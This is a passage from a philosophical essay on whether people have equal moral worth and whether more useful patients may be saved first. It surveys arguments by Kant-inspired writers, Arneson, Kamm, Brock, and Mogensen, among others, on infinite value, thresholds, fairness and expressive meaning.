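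Korsgaard also includes animals, but by a different argument. She argues that when we act, we claim the authority to choose and also assume that what is good for us is worth choosing. We make this assumption as creatures for whom things can go well or badly. Other animals are creatures of this kind too, so she thinks they are ends in themselves. The same argument covers human beings who will never choose anything for reasons.

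### What "beyond price" could mean

Kant's claim that dignity is "infinitely far above all price" could mean at least two things. Velleman thinks comparing people's value is inappropriate, because cherishing someone involves appreciating him on his own. A mother who works out which of her children is worth more has gone wrong, whatever the answer. Walden's *Great Beyond All Comparison* (2023) defends the stronger claim that the comparison is impossible, because a person's value is too great to have a size.

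Walden calls something a "thing" if all its value depends on its relation to people. A muffin, for example, is valuable because of the pleasure and nourishment it gives someone. Nothing can be worth more than whatever gives it its value, so Walden concludes that no thing is worth more than a person. But there is no limit to how valuable things could be. A serum that cures the Red Death would be better if it also cured the Blue Death, and better still with a dozen doses. If a person's value were finite, there could be a thing worth more, which contradicts Walden's conclusion. So a person's value is not finite.

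This does not yet rule out ranking people, because mathematicians since Georg Cantor have distinguished larger and smaller infinities. Walden notes that somebody could assign most people the smallest infinite value, natural aristocrats the next one up, and Napoleon or Walt Disney a much higher one. He replies that things can also have infinite value, with no upper limit. He imagines a people, the Setters, whose favourite game has sets as answers and who value larger sets more. Whatever infinite number we assign to a person, the Setters could value something more. So no number is large enough to express a person's worth, just as no set can contain every set.

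Walden's proof depends on moving from "no thing is worth more than the people it is good for" to "no thing is worth more than any one person". A vaccine for a million people may be worth no more than the million, but it could still be worth more than one of them, and someone who ranks lives by usefulness wants to make exactly that comparison. Another of Walden's examples avoids this problem. Veronica, who is alone in the world, values tea a quarter more every time she asks herself whether it is really valuable, and she asks faster and faster, so that the tea's value passes every finite amount within a short time. Only Veronica gives the tea its value, so she must have infinite value herself. Walden uses her to illustrate how free anyone's power of valuing is. But it is hard to believe that tea becomes infinitely valuable because one person keeps valuing it more, and we would need to assume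 that people are equal to conclude anything about the clerk from Veronica's case.

### Why save five people before one?

If each person's worth is unlimited or beyond comparison, it is not obvious why a lifeguard should swim towards five people instead of one. Walden accepts that much of ethics has no foundation if we have to settle conflicts between duties by comparing the worth of the people we owe them to, and no such comparison is possible. He leaves open whether ethics depends on such comparisons. He suggests that we should experience other people as sublime, with both humiliation and elevation, as we might experience a great mountain, but this does not much help the lifeguard decide whom to save.

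Andrew Bailey and Josh Rasmussen argued in 2020 that infinite value explains human equality. They held that people are equally valuable overall, although some are more useful than others. If overall value is value for one's own sake plus usefulness, and people have equal value for their own sakes, then this value must be so great that usefulness adds nothing to it. Durham and Pruss object in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?* that adding more people would not increase the total value either. They imagine a general who can win a war by bombing either a complex with 10 enemy soldiers in it or one with 10,000. If every life is worth the same infinite amount, the two losses are equal. A 99% chance of saving ten swimmers is likewise worth the same as a 1% chance of saving one, and a nuclear war that left a single survivor would not reduce the total value of human lives.

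Their remedy is to measure people's value with hyperreal numbers. These include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic, so if M is a positive infinite number, M + 1 and 2M are both larger than M. The numbers 100 and 10 in the table are invented.

| Value of one person | Five people | One person plus usefulness worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 110 |
| ∞, the only infinity | ∞ | ∞ |
| M, an infinite hyperreal | 5M | M + 10 |

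With the hyperreals, the lifeguard should head for the five, but the useful person is again worth slightly more than the useless one. The surgeon who will save four patients is worth far more, M for herself and 4M for them. Durham and Pruss accept that their model does not give people equal overall value. It does not make them exactly equal for their own sakes either. They think Mother Teresa had more value of this kind than Stalin, though the difference is an infinitely small fraction of what either had. But if a lifeboat had one place and there were nothing else to choose between two people, even that difference would always give the place to the slightly better person.

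The problem comes from counting a person's usefulness as part of her worth. We can count five swimmers as more than one without including the surgeon's usefulness in her own worth, just as a utilitarian counts the surgeon's years of life separately from those of her patients. A lifeguard might also go to the five because five people have a claim on her, without thinking of herself as adding up amounts of worth.

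### The Singer Problem

Singer raised a difficulty, which Arneson calls the "Singer Problem," for anyone who thinks human beings have a higher standing than other animals and equal standing with each other. If people count for more than dogs because they reason better, then people who reason better should apparently count for more than people who reason worse. Arneson compares the Kantian view to a rule that gives the highest moral standing to beings over six feet tall. If height determines standing, it is hard to see why someone seven feet tall should not outrank someone who only just qualifies.

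Kantians can reply that the capacity to choose ends does not come in degrees, so a man who chooses simple ends has it as fully as one who chooses sophisticated ones. Arneson answers with an imaginary creature that sets itself an end only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the end is to eat lunch. The creature can set ends, but few people would call it a person for that reason. We are impressed by the ability to choose sensibly, at a reasonable pace, in the light of complicated considerations, and people have that ability to different degrees.

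Another idea is that dignity lies in trying to do what one thinks is right, which even a very simple person can do. But Arneson thinks that genes and upbringing make this easier for some people than for others, and that even the ability to try probably varies. He also considers Harry Frankfurt's proposal that persons are beings who want to be moved by some of their desires and not by others. Having such wants seems closer to a yes-or-no matter, but it is not important enough to ground dignity. A deer that felt a passing revulsion at its own wish to graze would satisfy this condition, but we would not give it human rights.

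Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are a problem for views that ground moral worth in a capacity such as reason, even before we compare people who have that capacity to different degrees. Jeremy Bentham observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Any capacity that would set human beings above other animals seems to be one that some human beings lack. Potential may explain the worth of a baby, who will learn to reason, but not of someone who never will. We could say that such a person belongs to a species whose members normally reason, but MacLean asks why moral value should then pass, "like a royal title", from those who have earned it to their relatives.

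Robert Nozick suggested that members of a species may favour one another, as families do. Arneson replies that a permission is not enough, since we think C has a claim whether or not we feel like favouring him. If members of a species had a duty to favour their own, a Martian who wanted to save ten human beings would have to save one Martian with dementia instead. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, reports Bernard Williams's milder view that being human matters because it reminds us of the morally important characteristics that come with it. The reminder is useful with people we are tempted to overlook, but it cannot give C a characteristic he lacks.

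Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher who works on the ethics of killing, accepts some of the uncomfortable consequences. On the view Arneson discusses, the principles of justice that hold among persons do not cover human beings whose impairments rule out even minimal agency. McMahan also holds that people are unfortunate only to the extent that their lives fall short of what their own capacities and potential made possible. On this account, brain damage at the height of his powers would have been a worse misfortune for Bertrand Russell than being born with the abilities the damage left him.

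Arneson shows what McMahan's principle implies by comparing three people, whose expected well-being we can score with invented numbers. The first is poor and has little talent, and can expect 20 out of a possible 25. The second is poor but clever and charming, and can expect 60 out of 65. The third is rich and could have reached 100 before an accident, but can now expect 60. She falls furthest short of what was possible for her, so the principle implies that she is the most unfortunate and that the first person should help to compensate her. This is hard to accept. But Arneson faces the underlying problem too. He thinks that we should favour the worse-off among persons, but that this claim "rings false" when one of those compared falls below the threshold of personhood, which he has not been able to locate.

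### Ignoring what lies above a threshold

Rawls tried to solve the problem with what he called a range property. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, however near they are to the centre. Similarly, everyone who has at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and an idea of a good life is equally a moral person and is owed equal justice. Arneson agrees that these capacities are relevant, but objects that Rawls does not explain where to draw the circle or why distance from the centre stops mattering inside it.

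The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron answers that we often have good reasons for caring only whether something falls within a range. Hoboken is on the edge of New Jersey and Princeton is well inside it, but the state's laws apply equally in both, so it makes sense to ask only whether a town is in the state. To defend human equality, we need a similar reason for caring about the threshold. Waldron finds one in John Locke, who thought that anyone able to work out that God exists could know that he had been sent into the world on God's business. Being cleverer than that does not make anyone more God's servant. This explains why differences above the threshold don't count, but only a believer can use the explanation. Mcbride (2017), in *Moral Equality*, rejects Waldron's appeal to special interests along with other defences of range properties, and concludes that human value is neither equal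 nor unequal.

Ian Carter, a political philosopher at Pavia, offers a secular reason. He thinks respect requires us not to look too closely at people's capacities, and he calls this "opacity respect". A polling official checks that a voter is an adult on the register, but she would insult him if she went on to assess how well he reasons. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter accepts that people who share the range property still differ in their capacities. He argues that we construct a person's status, and that we ought to make it depend on whether the person is above the threshold, not on how far above.

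Everyday life requires us to assess each other sometimes. Hospitals, for example, have to know whether a surgeon can operate. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, therefore distinguishes two versions of the requirement. In one, it applies only between the state and its citizens. In the other, individuals have to ignore differences in each other's basic capacities for agency, and the state has to ignore some further capacities. Neither version obviously forbids the priority claim, because a doctor who asks whether a patient works in intensive care is not asking how good the patient is at being a rational agent. The ranking claim is harder to reconcile with the requirement, because it implies that we should treat one adult's interests as weightier than another's in every encounter.

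McBride charges Carter's argument with circularity, and the charge has some merit. We take offence at the official's questions because we already think that voters are equals. Someone who believed that clever people had more worth might not see why the official shouldn't ask how clever voters are. Carter explains well how equals should treat each other, but it is less clear that he has shown why people with unequal capacities should count as equals. His argument also does not help a person who is below the threshold.

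Andrea Sangiovanni, in *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), gives up the search for a property that makes people equal. Galeotti (2018) calls his approach negative because he provisionally assumes moral equality, looks at violations of it, and asks what is wrong with them. Sangiovanni concludes that treating people as inferior, for example by stigmatising them or using them as tools, is wrong when it attacks their ability to maintain an integral sense of self, roughly a sense of themselves as whole people with some control over how others see them. This explains much of what is wrong with slavery and caste. It doesn't rule out every ranking, because a hospital could quietly prefer the surgeon to the clerk without humiliating anyone, and the clerk might never find out. It is also hard to apply to someone who has never had a sense of self.

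### Personhood as an achievement

All these views try to keep moral standing separate from achievement. But the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984) that personhood is an achievement. In the tradition he describes, human beings are not persons at birth. They become persons by growing into a community, taking part in its rituals and meeting its obligations, and they can fail. An elder is more of a person than a young man. Menkiti points to funerals, which are brief for small children and elaborate for the old.

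Meeting Menkiti's standard is different from being useful. An inventor who saves thousands of lives but neglects his parents and ignores his neighbours might do badly by it, while a frail grandmother who can no longer work might do extremely well. But a hermit would have little chance of becoming a person, and if personhood decided whose interests count, he would be no better off than under the grounding claim.

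Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, drew on the thought of the Akan people to reject Menkiti's account. He explains that when the Akan say a cruel or selfish man is not a person, they are criticising his conduct, not denying him the claims of a human being. They also say that everyone is a child of God and no one is a child of the earth. In Gyekye's view, people can spend their lives working for social standing, but their capacity for moral judgement already makes them persons. He thinks communities are essential to people's lives but do not make them persons.

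Menkiti may have been closer to this than he sounds. He quotes with approval Rawls's view that we owe justice to those who are capable of a sense of justice, even if they have not yet developed it. That would include infants, whom Menkiti does not yet count as persons. If so, his personhood is closer to merit than to moral worth, and an elder can have more of it without having a stronger claim to medicine. Starting from community also need not lead to hierarchy. Metz, in *An African Egalitarianism*, sets out to derive a theory of economic justice from sub-Saharan ethics instead of from utilitarian or Kantian principles. Gyekye grounds worth in the capacity for moral judgement, which still varies from person to person, so he faces Arneson's question too.

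### Would degrees favour the useful?

Even if every reply to Arneson fails and worth varies with the ability to reason, ranking people by worth would not rank them by usefulness. A brilliant hermit would rank above a plumber of ordinary intelligence on whom a whole town depends, and the surgeon would keep her rank after her hands were ruined. Anyone who claims that useful people have more worth would still need a separate argument for it.

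Usefulness also comes in degrees, and it varies more than reason does. The general becomes less useful when the war ends, and the surgeon when a colleague arrives. Infants and people like C do at least as badly by this standard as by Kant's. Arneson lists Gauthier's contractarianism among the theories that avoid the Singer Problem, but it does so because it never claimed that people are equal. Utilitarianism also avoids the problem, because it gives equal weight to interests without ranking the beings who have them, and Arneson counts this modestly in its favour.

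The accounts in this section explain why two hermits should both get medicine, which the grounding claim cannot, but none of them proves that people are equal. Korsgaard has to assume that everyone else shares the ground on which I claim standing, and Rawls and Carter have to assume that differences above some threshold do not matter. Arneson discusses a more modest position, that anyone who wants to treat people differently has to give a relevant reason. He doubts that this captures everything people believe about equality, but it handles some cases well. If the surgeon and the clerk have the same headache, the surgeon's better reasoning is not a relevant reason to give her the aspirin, because it does not make her pain any worse. Killing is a harder case. Many people think it is worse to kill a human being than a dog partly because a human being can plan and hope for a future, and some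 people can do this much more than others.

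## Rescue cases: may the more useful person be saved first?

Even if the surgeon and the clerk have equal worth, the hospital has only one dose. A doctor who accepts the priority claim wants to give it to the surgeon because more people will then live, and she can still agree with everything Kant or Vlastos says about the clerk's worth. The American philosopher Frances Kamm thinks this doctor would be treating the clerk unfairly, though Kamm does not think usefulness is always irrelevant.

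### The runner and the surgeon

In the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Kamm imagines three people who will die without a certain drug. We have some of it but can reach only two of them, one of whom is a fast runner. If we treat him, he will take a share of the drug to the third, and both will live. If we treat the other person we can reach, only she will live. Kamm thinks we may choose the runner.

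Suppose the distant patient needs an operation instead of the drug, and the useful man is a surgeon who will perform it if he survives. We can still save either one person or two, and the choice still depends on what one of them can do. But Kamm thinks it would be unfair to choose the surgeon for this reason.

Brock (2003), in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, quotes Kamm's explanation. The runner's distant patient needs what we are handing out as much as the woman we turn away does, whereas the surgeon's patient needs a surgeon. Kamm thinks that with a scarce drug we should aim for the best outcome "for which our resource was specifically designed", which is curing people who have the disease, rather than try to do as much good as possible by whatever means.

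In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, Kamm describes a similar pair of cases. In the first, a doctor and a janitor both need an organ transplant, and the doctor would go on to save five people. Kamm would not give the doctor priority. In the second, she has several organs, most of which could save five people across a river she is too weak to cross. One of two patients on her side would be strong enough after a transplant to take the organs across. She thinks she may treat that patient first. Treating the more useful patient saves five extra people in both cases, so the number saved cannot explain why she judges the cases differently.

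Much then depends on what a resource is for. Du Toit and Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, point out that a company might develop a cancer drug such as cetuximab to shrink tumours, to lengthen lives or to make money, and that nobody designed kidneys. Persad and du Toit (2019), in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, add the example of thalidomide, which its makers sold as a sedative and doctors later found to work against cancer. If drugs should serve only their original purpose, it seems wrong to give thalidomide to cancer patients. Kamm could say that the purpose of every drug is to promote health, but saving the surgeon promotes health too. The philosopher James Griffin similarly objected, in a comment on Brock's paper, that doctors are medical resources themselves, so a hospital that saves the surgeon is using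 its resources for their purpose of saving lives.

Du Toit and Millum test whether the purpose of a cure matters by imagining two patients who need the only dose of a cure for cystic fibrosis. One of them has a child who will die without her help. The child has cystic fibrosis in one version and a different fatal disease in the other. If the purpose of the cure mattered, we would have a reason to favour the mother only in the first version, but it is hard to believe that the child's diagnosis makes this difference. Kamm might answer that the child gets no share of our dose in either version, so neither gives us a reason. She would then have to hold that we may favour a mother who would split the dose with her child, but not one who would nurse the child through another illness, although in both cases the child dies if we choose the other patient.

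### Passing someone over for not being useful

Kamm also has a Kantian objection to choosing the surgeon. It concerns the clerk we turn away, since the surgeon gets the drug he wants and has no complaint. We usually treat a person as a mere means by using his services without considering his interests. As du Toit and Millum report her argument, we also treat the clerk as a mere means when we ask whether he would serve our purposes and turn him away because he would not. Brock finds this convincing, and says that patients we reject on this ground are "treated solely as means".

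Du Toit and Millum reply with a clear case of treating people only as means. A sweatshop owner gives his workers a break because he discovers they make more clothes with one. The break is good for the workers, but he would cancel it if output fell. A doctor who chooses the surgeon is different, because she counts the clerk's life as a reason to treat him whether or not he is useful to others. If the surgeon were not ill, or there were a second dose, she would treat the clerk. A doctor who holds the grounding claim does resemble the owner, and the charge applies to her, because she sees no reason to treat a hermit even when she has medicine to spare.

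Mogensen (2019), in *Meaning, medicine, and merit*, also thinks it is confused to object that saving the more useful patient treats people as mere means. He uses other philosophers as a means of testing his ideas, for example, and they have no reason to object. Treating people as *mere* means is close to treating them as objects without sense or reason, and a doctor can choose between two patients without doing that.

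The surgeon's patients are also ends in themselves. *The Mere Means Objection* (Chappell 2023) illustrates this with a case in which you have enough medicine for either one adult or two children. A pharmacist and two children are about to die. Three other children are severely ill and will die before anyone else can reach them. If you save the pharmacist, she can make more medicine in time for those three, but not for the first two. So you can save either four people or two. Chappell says that a utilitarian who saves the pharmacist does not value her life more than a child's, and that Kamm gives too little weight to the other three children.

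Chappell then replaces the pharmacist with a machine. You can give the medicine to the two children now, or put it in a duplicator that will eventually produce enough for the other three. Choosing the duplicator saves three people instead of two, and hardly anyone would say it treats the two children as mere means. Saving the pharmacist saves the same three children and the pharmacist too, and Chappell asks how that could be worse.

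A defender of Kamm could say that using the duplicator involves no comparison between people, whereas the two children are passed over for the pharmacist because of something they cannot do. The children might well find this more hurtful. But if they asked why they had not been given the medicine, the answer would be much the same in both cases, namely that you could save more people by using it another way.

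Kamm's own river case causes her more trouble. She argues that we treat a person as a mere means when we pass him over because he cannot serve our goal. We do this to the patient who is too weak to cross the river, and she accepts that choosing the stronger patient violates the principle against treating people as mere means. Yet she judges the choice permissible, and tells Voorhoeve that such cases may undermine the principle. If we may sometimes pass people over for not being useful, then doing so to the clerk does not by itself show that we wrong him.

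### Equal claims and equal chances

Brock has a better objection, which does not depend on Kant. He borrows from the philosopher John Broome a distinction between a claim, which is a duty owed to the person herself, and other reasons for giving her something. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill with the same disease, but one group has jobs and the other has retired. Treating the workers would save their employers money, which is a reason to treat them but does not give them a claim to treatment. If medical need is what gives people claims, the two groups have equal claims, and fairness requires us to satisfy them equally. When we cannot treat everyone, we can give everyone a fair chance.

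This explains how the clerk could have a complaint even though the doctor values his life fully. But Brock thinks treating the surgeon could do enough good to justify the choice, even though it would still be unfair to the clerk. He gives no rule for how much good is enough, and thinks societies may reasonably settle this differently through fair democratic procedures.

It is also not obvious what counts as a fair chance. When a surgeon would save one other patient, Brock favours a lottery that gives each side a chance in proportion to its number of people. For our surgeon, who will save four patients, the options are as follows.

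| How the doctor chooses | Clerk's chance of the dose | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it to the surgeon | 0 | 5 |
| Lottery in proportion to numbers | 1 in 6 | 4.33 |
| Coin toss | 1 in 2 | 3 |

The surgeon and the clerk need the dose equally, so if only their needs mattered, the doctor should toss a coin. The proportional lottery gives the surgeon's side a five in six chance because it also counts the four patients. Brock says the surgeon, the surgeon's patient and the person who would lose to them all have equal claims on us. This seems right, but it means the surgeon's usefulness affects his chance of getting the dose, even though it adds nothing to his own claim. Brock's remaining objection is then to letting the larger number win automatically.

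Du Toit and Millum argue that we should not ignore people who would benefit only indirectly from a rescue. Suppose two patients need the same life-saving treatment, and one is the mother of a sick child who will die without her care. Ignoring the child because she benefits indirectly would give no weight to her interest in staying alive. The childless patient might still complain that he should not automatically lose to the other two. But suppose all three need a drug, and the only dose could save either him or both the others, who need half a dose each. Du Toit and Millum think he has the same complaint here, if he has one at all. The child benefits directly in this case and indirectly in the first, so indirectness cannot be what makes the choice unfair.

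One remaining worry about fairness is that favouring useful people makes existing inequalities worse, as it would if employed patients always came before unemployed ones. It often does, but not always. In du Toit and Millum's example of a surgeon competing with a millionaire on holiday, the more useful person is the worse off of the two. They also compare manual labourers and office workers who need rehabilitation after road accidents. If both groups would gain equally in health, doctors who ignore indirect benefits will have no reason to favour either. But the labourers lose more work through a physical disability, so counting the effects on patients' families favours the poorer group. Persad and du Toit add that counting indirect benefits need not favour chief executives, since someone else can often take over the job with little loss.

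The other worry is that the benefit to each person may be small. Employers' savings may amount to a few pence for each of a million people, while the patient who misses treatment loses a great deal. In *Are There Irrelevant Utilities?*, Kamm discusses when to disregard a small extra good in choosing between equal numbers of lives. Suppose that we can save one man, or save another man and also cure a third person's sore throat. It seems wrong to deny the first man an even chance of living in order to cure a sore throat. This supports Scanlon's view of Jones and the football match, but it does not apply to the surgeon, whose patients have as much to lose as the clerk.

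The philosophers Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Sigurd Lauridsen defended a view in 2010 that takes account of both points. Drawing on Scanlon's contractualism, they argue that health care managers should sometimes accept worse health outcomes to serve more urgent interests of other kinds. As Persad and du Toit quote them, health care usually does more to keep opportunities open than "modest extra income" does, so we should not neglect unemployed patients to treat productive ones better. They add that some other interests, such as basic education, matter just as much as health care. On this view, a village's only teacher might have some priority over another patient, but a banker whose recovery would slightly raise everyone's pension would have none.

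### Who decides, and how well

Brock also has practical reasons for ignoring indirect benefits. Doctors have no training in predicting who will do good, and the further ahead they look, the less reliable their guesses become. Their estimates may also reflect prejudice. People tend to undervalue work done at home, most of it by women, so any calculation of patients' usefulness would probably favour men. (A committee in Seattle that chose dialysis patients partly by their value to society in the 1960s met much the same objection.)

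Persad and du Toit reply that a measure can be easy to use and still measure the wrong thing. Polling one's classmates is easier than holding a national election, but it is a poor way to find out what the nation's voters want. They want governments to collect better evidence about indirect benefits. This is a good answer for a ministry choosing between a tuberculosis programme and a cancer programme, but a doctor choosing between two patients tonight cannot wait for the evidence.

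Brock thinks it matters who is choosing. Legislators who divide money between hospitals and roads should consider all the effects, since they are responsible for the economy as well as health, and they are not ranking patients. A doctor at the bedside should consider only her patients, because frightened and vulnerable people need to know that she is on their side. The line is less clear between these levels. An official might fund treatment for drug addiction because addiction costs employers so much, and say that she is choosing between diseases, not people. But Brock notes that addiction costs employers money only when the patient would otherwise be working. By the same reasoning, the official should favour programmes for people of working age over those for the elderly, which does rank patients by their usefulness.

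Du Toit and Millum consider one more reason, based on people's expectations. If donors gave their organs on the understanding that doctors would consider only the recipients' own needs and prospects, it would be wrong to start favouring useful recipients without telling the donors. But a government can announce a new policy and let people decide again whether to donate. If many then refused, that would be a reason to reconsider the policy, whatever we think of the surgeon.

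### Separate spheres

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed by different principles, depending on what the goods mean to the people who share them. Nobody should be able to buy a political office, because of what we understand such an office to be. Similarly, medical care should go to people who need it, and Walzer says we experience all other criteria "as distortions". If income or talent determined who got treatment, success in one sphere of life would give people an unfair advantage in another.

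Brock uses an example to separate the question of whether medicine should serve only health from the question of indirect benefits. A medicine will cure either of two patients, but it will also make one of them very wise. The wisdom is arguably a direct benefit, because it goes to the patient himself, but it is not a health benefit. In the surgeon's case, the benefits go to other people but are health benefits. A rule that medicine should serve only health therefore gives us no reason to ignore the surgeon's patients. Mogensen points out that even favouring high earners could serve health, if the government spent their extra taxes on hospitals for the poorest people.

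Meanings can also change. According to Brock, Germany's nineteenth-century attempt at universal health care was partly meant to strengthen the state by providing a healthier workforce. If a society decided that its hospitals should serve both its citizens' health and its economy, it would not be misunderstanding what hospitals are, so we would need some other argument to show that it had made a moral mistake.

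Persad and du Toit think that both critics and defenders have misread Walzer. He wanted public health care so that illness would not deprive people of their other goods, but this does not imply that a health service should ignore its effects on those goods. They also note that being different does not make something more important, since every person is different from everyone else and this does not entitle anyone to go first. They illustrate the danger of keeping the spheres too separate with a health ministry that releases a foreign insect-eating species to reduce malaria. The environment ministry then spends its budget on exterminating the species, without considering the resulting malaria deaths.

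Mogensen adds that if two patients have equal needs, a doctor who tosses a coin is also letting something other than need decide. One answer is that a lottery gives each patient a chance, which is part of what he has a claim to. Mogensen doubts this, because if a court tossed a coin to decide whether to give him a fair trial and he lost, it would not console him that he had had a 50% chance of justice.

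### Mogensen's search for an egalitarian objection

Many people feel that it would be unequal for a public health service to favour patients who contribute more, even to break ties. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, asks which kind of equality this would violate. Utilitarian equality, which gives equal weight to everybody's welfare, can't explain the objection, because it implies that the service should favour these patients.

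Inequality may not explain what is wrong with favouring useful people, because favouring them can make the distribution of welfare more equal. Mogensen gives an example. Arkady starts with 4 units of whatever egalitarians care about, Baruq with 2, and Cathy and Desmond with none. Treatment would give either Arkady or Baruq 2 more units, but treating Arkady would also raise Cathy and Desmond to 1 each. Treating Arkady gives the more equal result as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

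| | Arkady | Baruq | Cathy | Desmond | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Arkady | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Treat Baruq | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |

The coefficient is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times the total. The gaps add up to 16 in both rows, so the coefficient is 16 ÷ (4 × 10) = 0.40 if we treat Arkady and 16 ÷ (4 × 8) = 0.50 if we treat Baruq. Treating Arkady, who is both the better-off patient and the useful one, therefore leaves the group more equal.

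The example is a little fragile. The sum of the gaps stays the same, so the coefficient falls only because the people have more in total, and the widest gap grows from 4 to 5. Someone who cares about the gaps themselves might see no improvement in equality, though she would probably be glad that the two worst-off people no longer have nothing. The result also depends on how well off the people Arkady helps are to begin with. If Cathy and Desmond had started at 5 and risen to 6, treating Arkady would give a coefficient of 0.15, and treating Baruq about 0.06. But Mogensen needs only one such case, because he wants to know whether favouring useful people is inherently unequal.

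Luck egalitarians object only to inequalities that people did not choose. They may dislike favouring surgeons because talent and education depend heavily on the accident of birth. Mogensen replies that even if all the inequalities in the table are due to luck, treating Arkady still reduces them. A luck egalitarian could instead strictly forbid distributing medicine according to luck, whatever the overall result. But then it is hard to explain why we may toss a coin, which also distributes medicine by luck. She may say that a coin toss is acceptable when the reasons on both sides are equally strong, but whether they are equally strong is the point in dispute, since Cathy and Desmond have something at stake.

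Relational egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson care less about who has what than about whether citizens treat each other as equals. They could say that favouring surgeons turns everyone else into second-class citizens. Mogensen thinks there is some truth in this, but that it doesn't explain why favouring surgeons is wrong. If one of two partners in a market stall pockets all the profits, he fails to treat the other as an equal, but he does so by taking more than his share, which already explains why he acts unjustly. Similarly, we would have to say what is unfair about choosing the surgeon before we could conclude that it fails to treat the clerk as an equal.

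He makes one exception, for expressions of contempt. If you tell me that I am beneath you, or just curl your lip at me, you fail to treat me as an equal, and there is no need to look for a deeper wrong. So he suggests that the objection to favouring useful patients is about what the practice would express, and he calls this a semiotic objection.

### What the policy would express

A hospital that chose the surgeon to save more lives would not intend to insult the clerk, so Mogensen has to explain how a practice can express something that nobody means by it. He imagines a cartoon of a British finance minister who has cut services for vulnerable people, which happens to look very like Goya's painting of the god Saturn eating his son. Because the painting is so famous, the cartoon shows the minister devouring those he should protect, even if the artist only wanted to draw a monster. Practices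 can also take on a meaning through resemblance. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that when police stop black people more often, this expresses something demeaning because it resembles familiar racist practices, even if the police rely on accurate statistics and have no prejudice.

Mogensen argues that favouring useful patients has a demeaning meaning in Britain because of two common beliefs. People see treatment by the National Health Service as something the community owes each of its members. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who founded the service, refused to charge richer patients because he feared a two-tier system, with one standard "below and one above the salt". Many people also believe that talented and hardworking people deserve more. Treating useful patients first therefore looks like a reward for merit, even if the officials responsible are utilitarians who do not believe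 in desert. It would represent some citizens as more deserving of a good that marks them all as equals.

The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not thinking about the worst* similarly warns that people given lower priority for ventilators would probably see the policy as "a statement that they are dispensable". This fear seems reasonable, but a patient can also feel dispensable when doctors pass him over because he is less likely to survive, a criterion most people accept. Hospitals can reduce the insult by explaining their reasons, though they may not remove it.

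Mogensen finds some support for his theory in surveys, where people object much less to favouring parents of young children than to favouring people who contribute more to society. Being a parent is not usually a sign of talent or hard work, so favouring parents looks less like rewarding merit. But a small child urgently needs a parent, so Lippert-Rasmussen and Lauridsen could also have predicted this finding. It therefore does not favour Mogensen's theory over its rivals.

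He is inclined to think that a practice is wrong in this way only if it has a demeaning meaning and someone takes offence. His objection would then not apply to a hospital that secretly favoured surgeons, yet most people would think the secrecy made matters worse. Perhaps the secrecy would be a separate wrong, or perhaps, as Brock would say, the clerk has lost a fair chance whether or not he knows it.

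Mogensen describes objections of this kind as powerful, because people care deeply about their status, but flimsy, because meanings can change. If a useful practice is wrong only because of its meaning, we have reason to change the meaning and keep the practice. He would not want people to stop seeing health care as something they can claim from the state, but he would be glad if they thought less about merit. He leaves readers to judge whether the insult outweighs the benefits.

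### Does the objection reach private donors?

Mogensen thinks the objection does not apply outside a public health service. He imagines a donor who wants to do as much good as possible and is choosing between deworming programmes for children. Economic growth is faster in India than in much of sub-Saharan Africa, so healthier workers in India may produce more wealth in the long run. The donor and the recipients live in different countries with different cultures, and they share no institution that would make his choice express a view of their standing. Mogensen concludes that a donor who counts indirect benefits is arguably doing nothing objectionable.

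He expects us to feel some unease about this but thinks we should give it little weight. We often apply meanings in contexts where they do not belong. Young children tend to think that things could not have had different names, and a Western traveller may feel uncomfortable seeing a swastika on a Buddhist temple in Korea. Our unease about the donor may be a similar mistake.

Kamm's cases are a good test of this explanation. She imagines handing out organs on her own, outside any health service, and still thinks she should not favour the doctor over the janitor. Mogensen has to say that what the choice would mean in an ordinary hospital is influencing her judgment. That may be true, but anyone could dismiss an inconvenient judgment this way, so the explanation needs independent support. If he is right, people should be less uneasy about saving the more useful person first in places where health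 care is not a mark of citizenship, or where few people believe in meritocracy.

In the blog post *Giving priority to good people*, the philosopher Will Crouch also starts with a private rescuer. He imagines coming across two people who are drowning, a factory worker and a medical researcher close to a discovery that will save tens of thousands of lives. He says that both lives are equally valuable in themselves, but that he should save the researcher because of the other lives at stake. He then recommends that health services and schools reason the same way. Several readers were appalled. One sarcastically proposed keeping hospital beds free for promising scientists, and another thought it unfair to decide a person's treatment by statistics about similar people. Most of the complaints concerned institutions or the difficulty of prediction, and hardly any concerned a rescuer who knows what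 the researcher will do. A few blog comments are weak evidence, but they fit Mogensen's view that the setting matters.

Mogensen's own theory, however, gives us a reason to doubt that donors' choices are always acceptable. If a practice can take on a meaning by resembling a better-known one, then a wealthy Westerner who ranks poor countries by the productivity of their workers may express something he does not intend. For centuries, colonial governments valued Africans and Asians for their labour, and people in many countries know it. Émile Torres's reaction to Beckstead's remark about rich and poor countries suggests that this meaning can be understood across borders. Mogensen could reply that a private donation is not public enough to express anything, which is plausible for someone who gives fifty pounds a month. It is less plausible for a foundation that pays for much of a country's health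 care, since patients there may see its priorities much as British patients see those of the National Health Service. Persad and du Toit ask how international funders should choose between countries, but do not answer the question.

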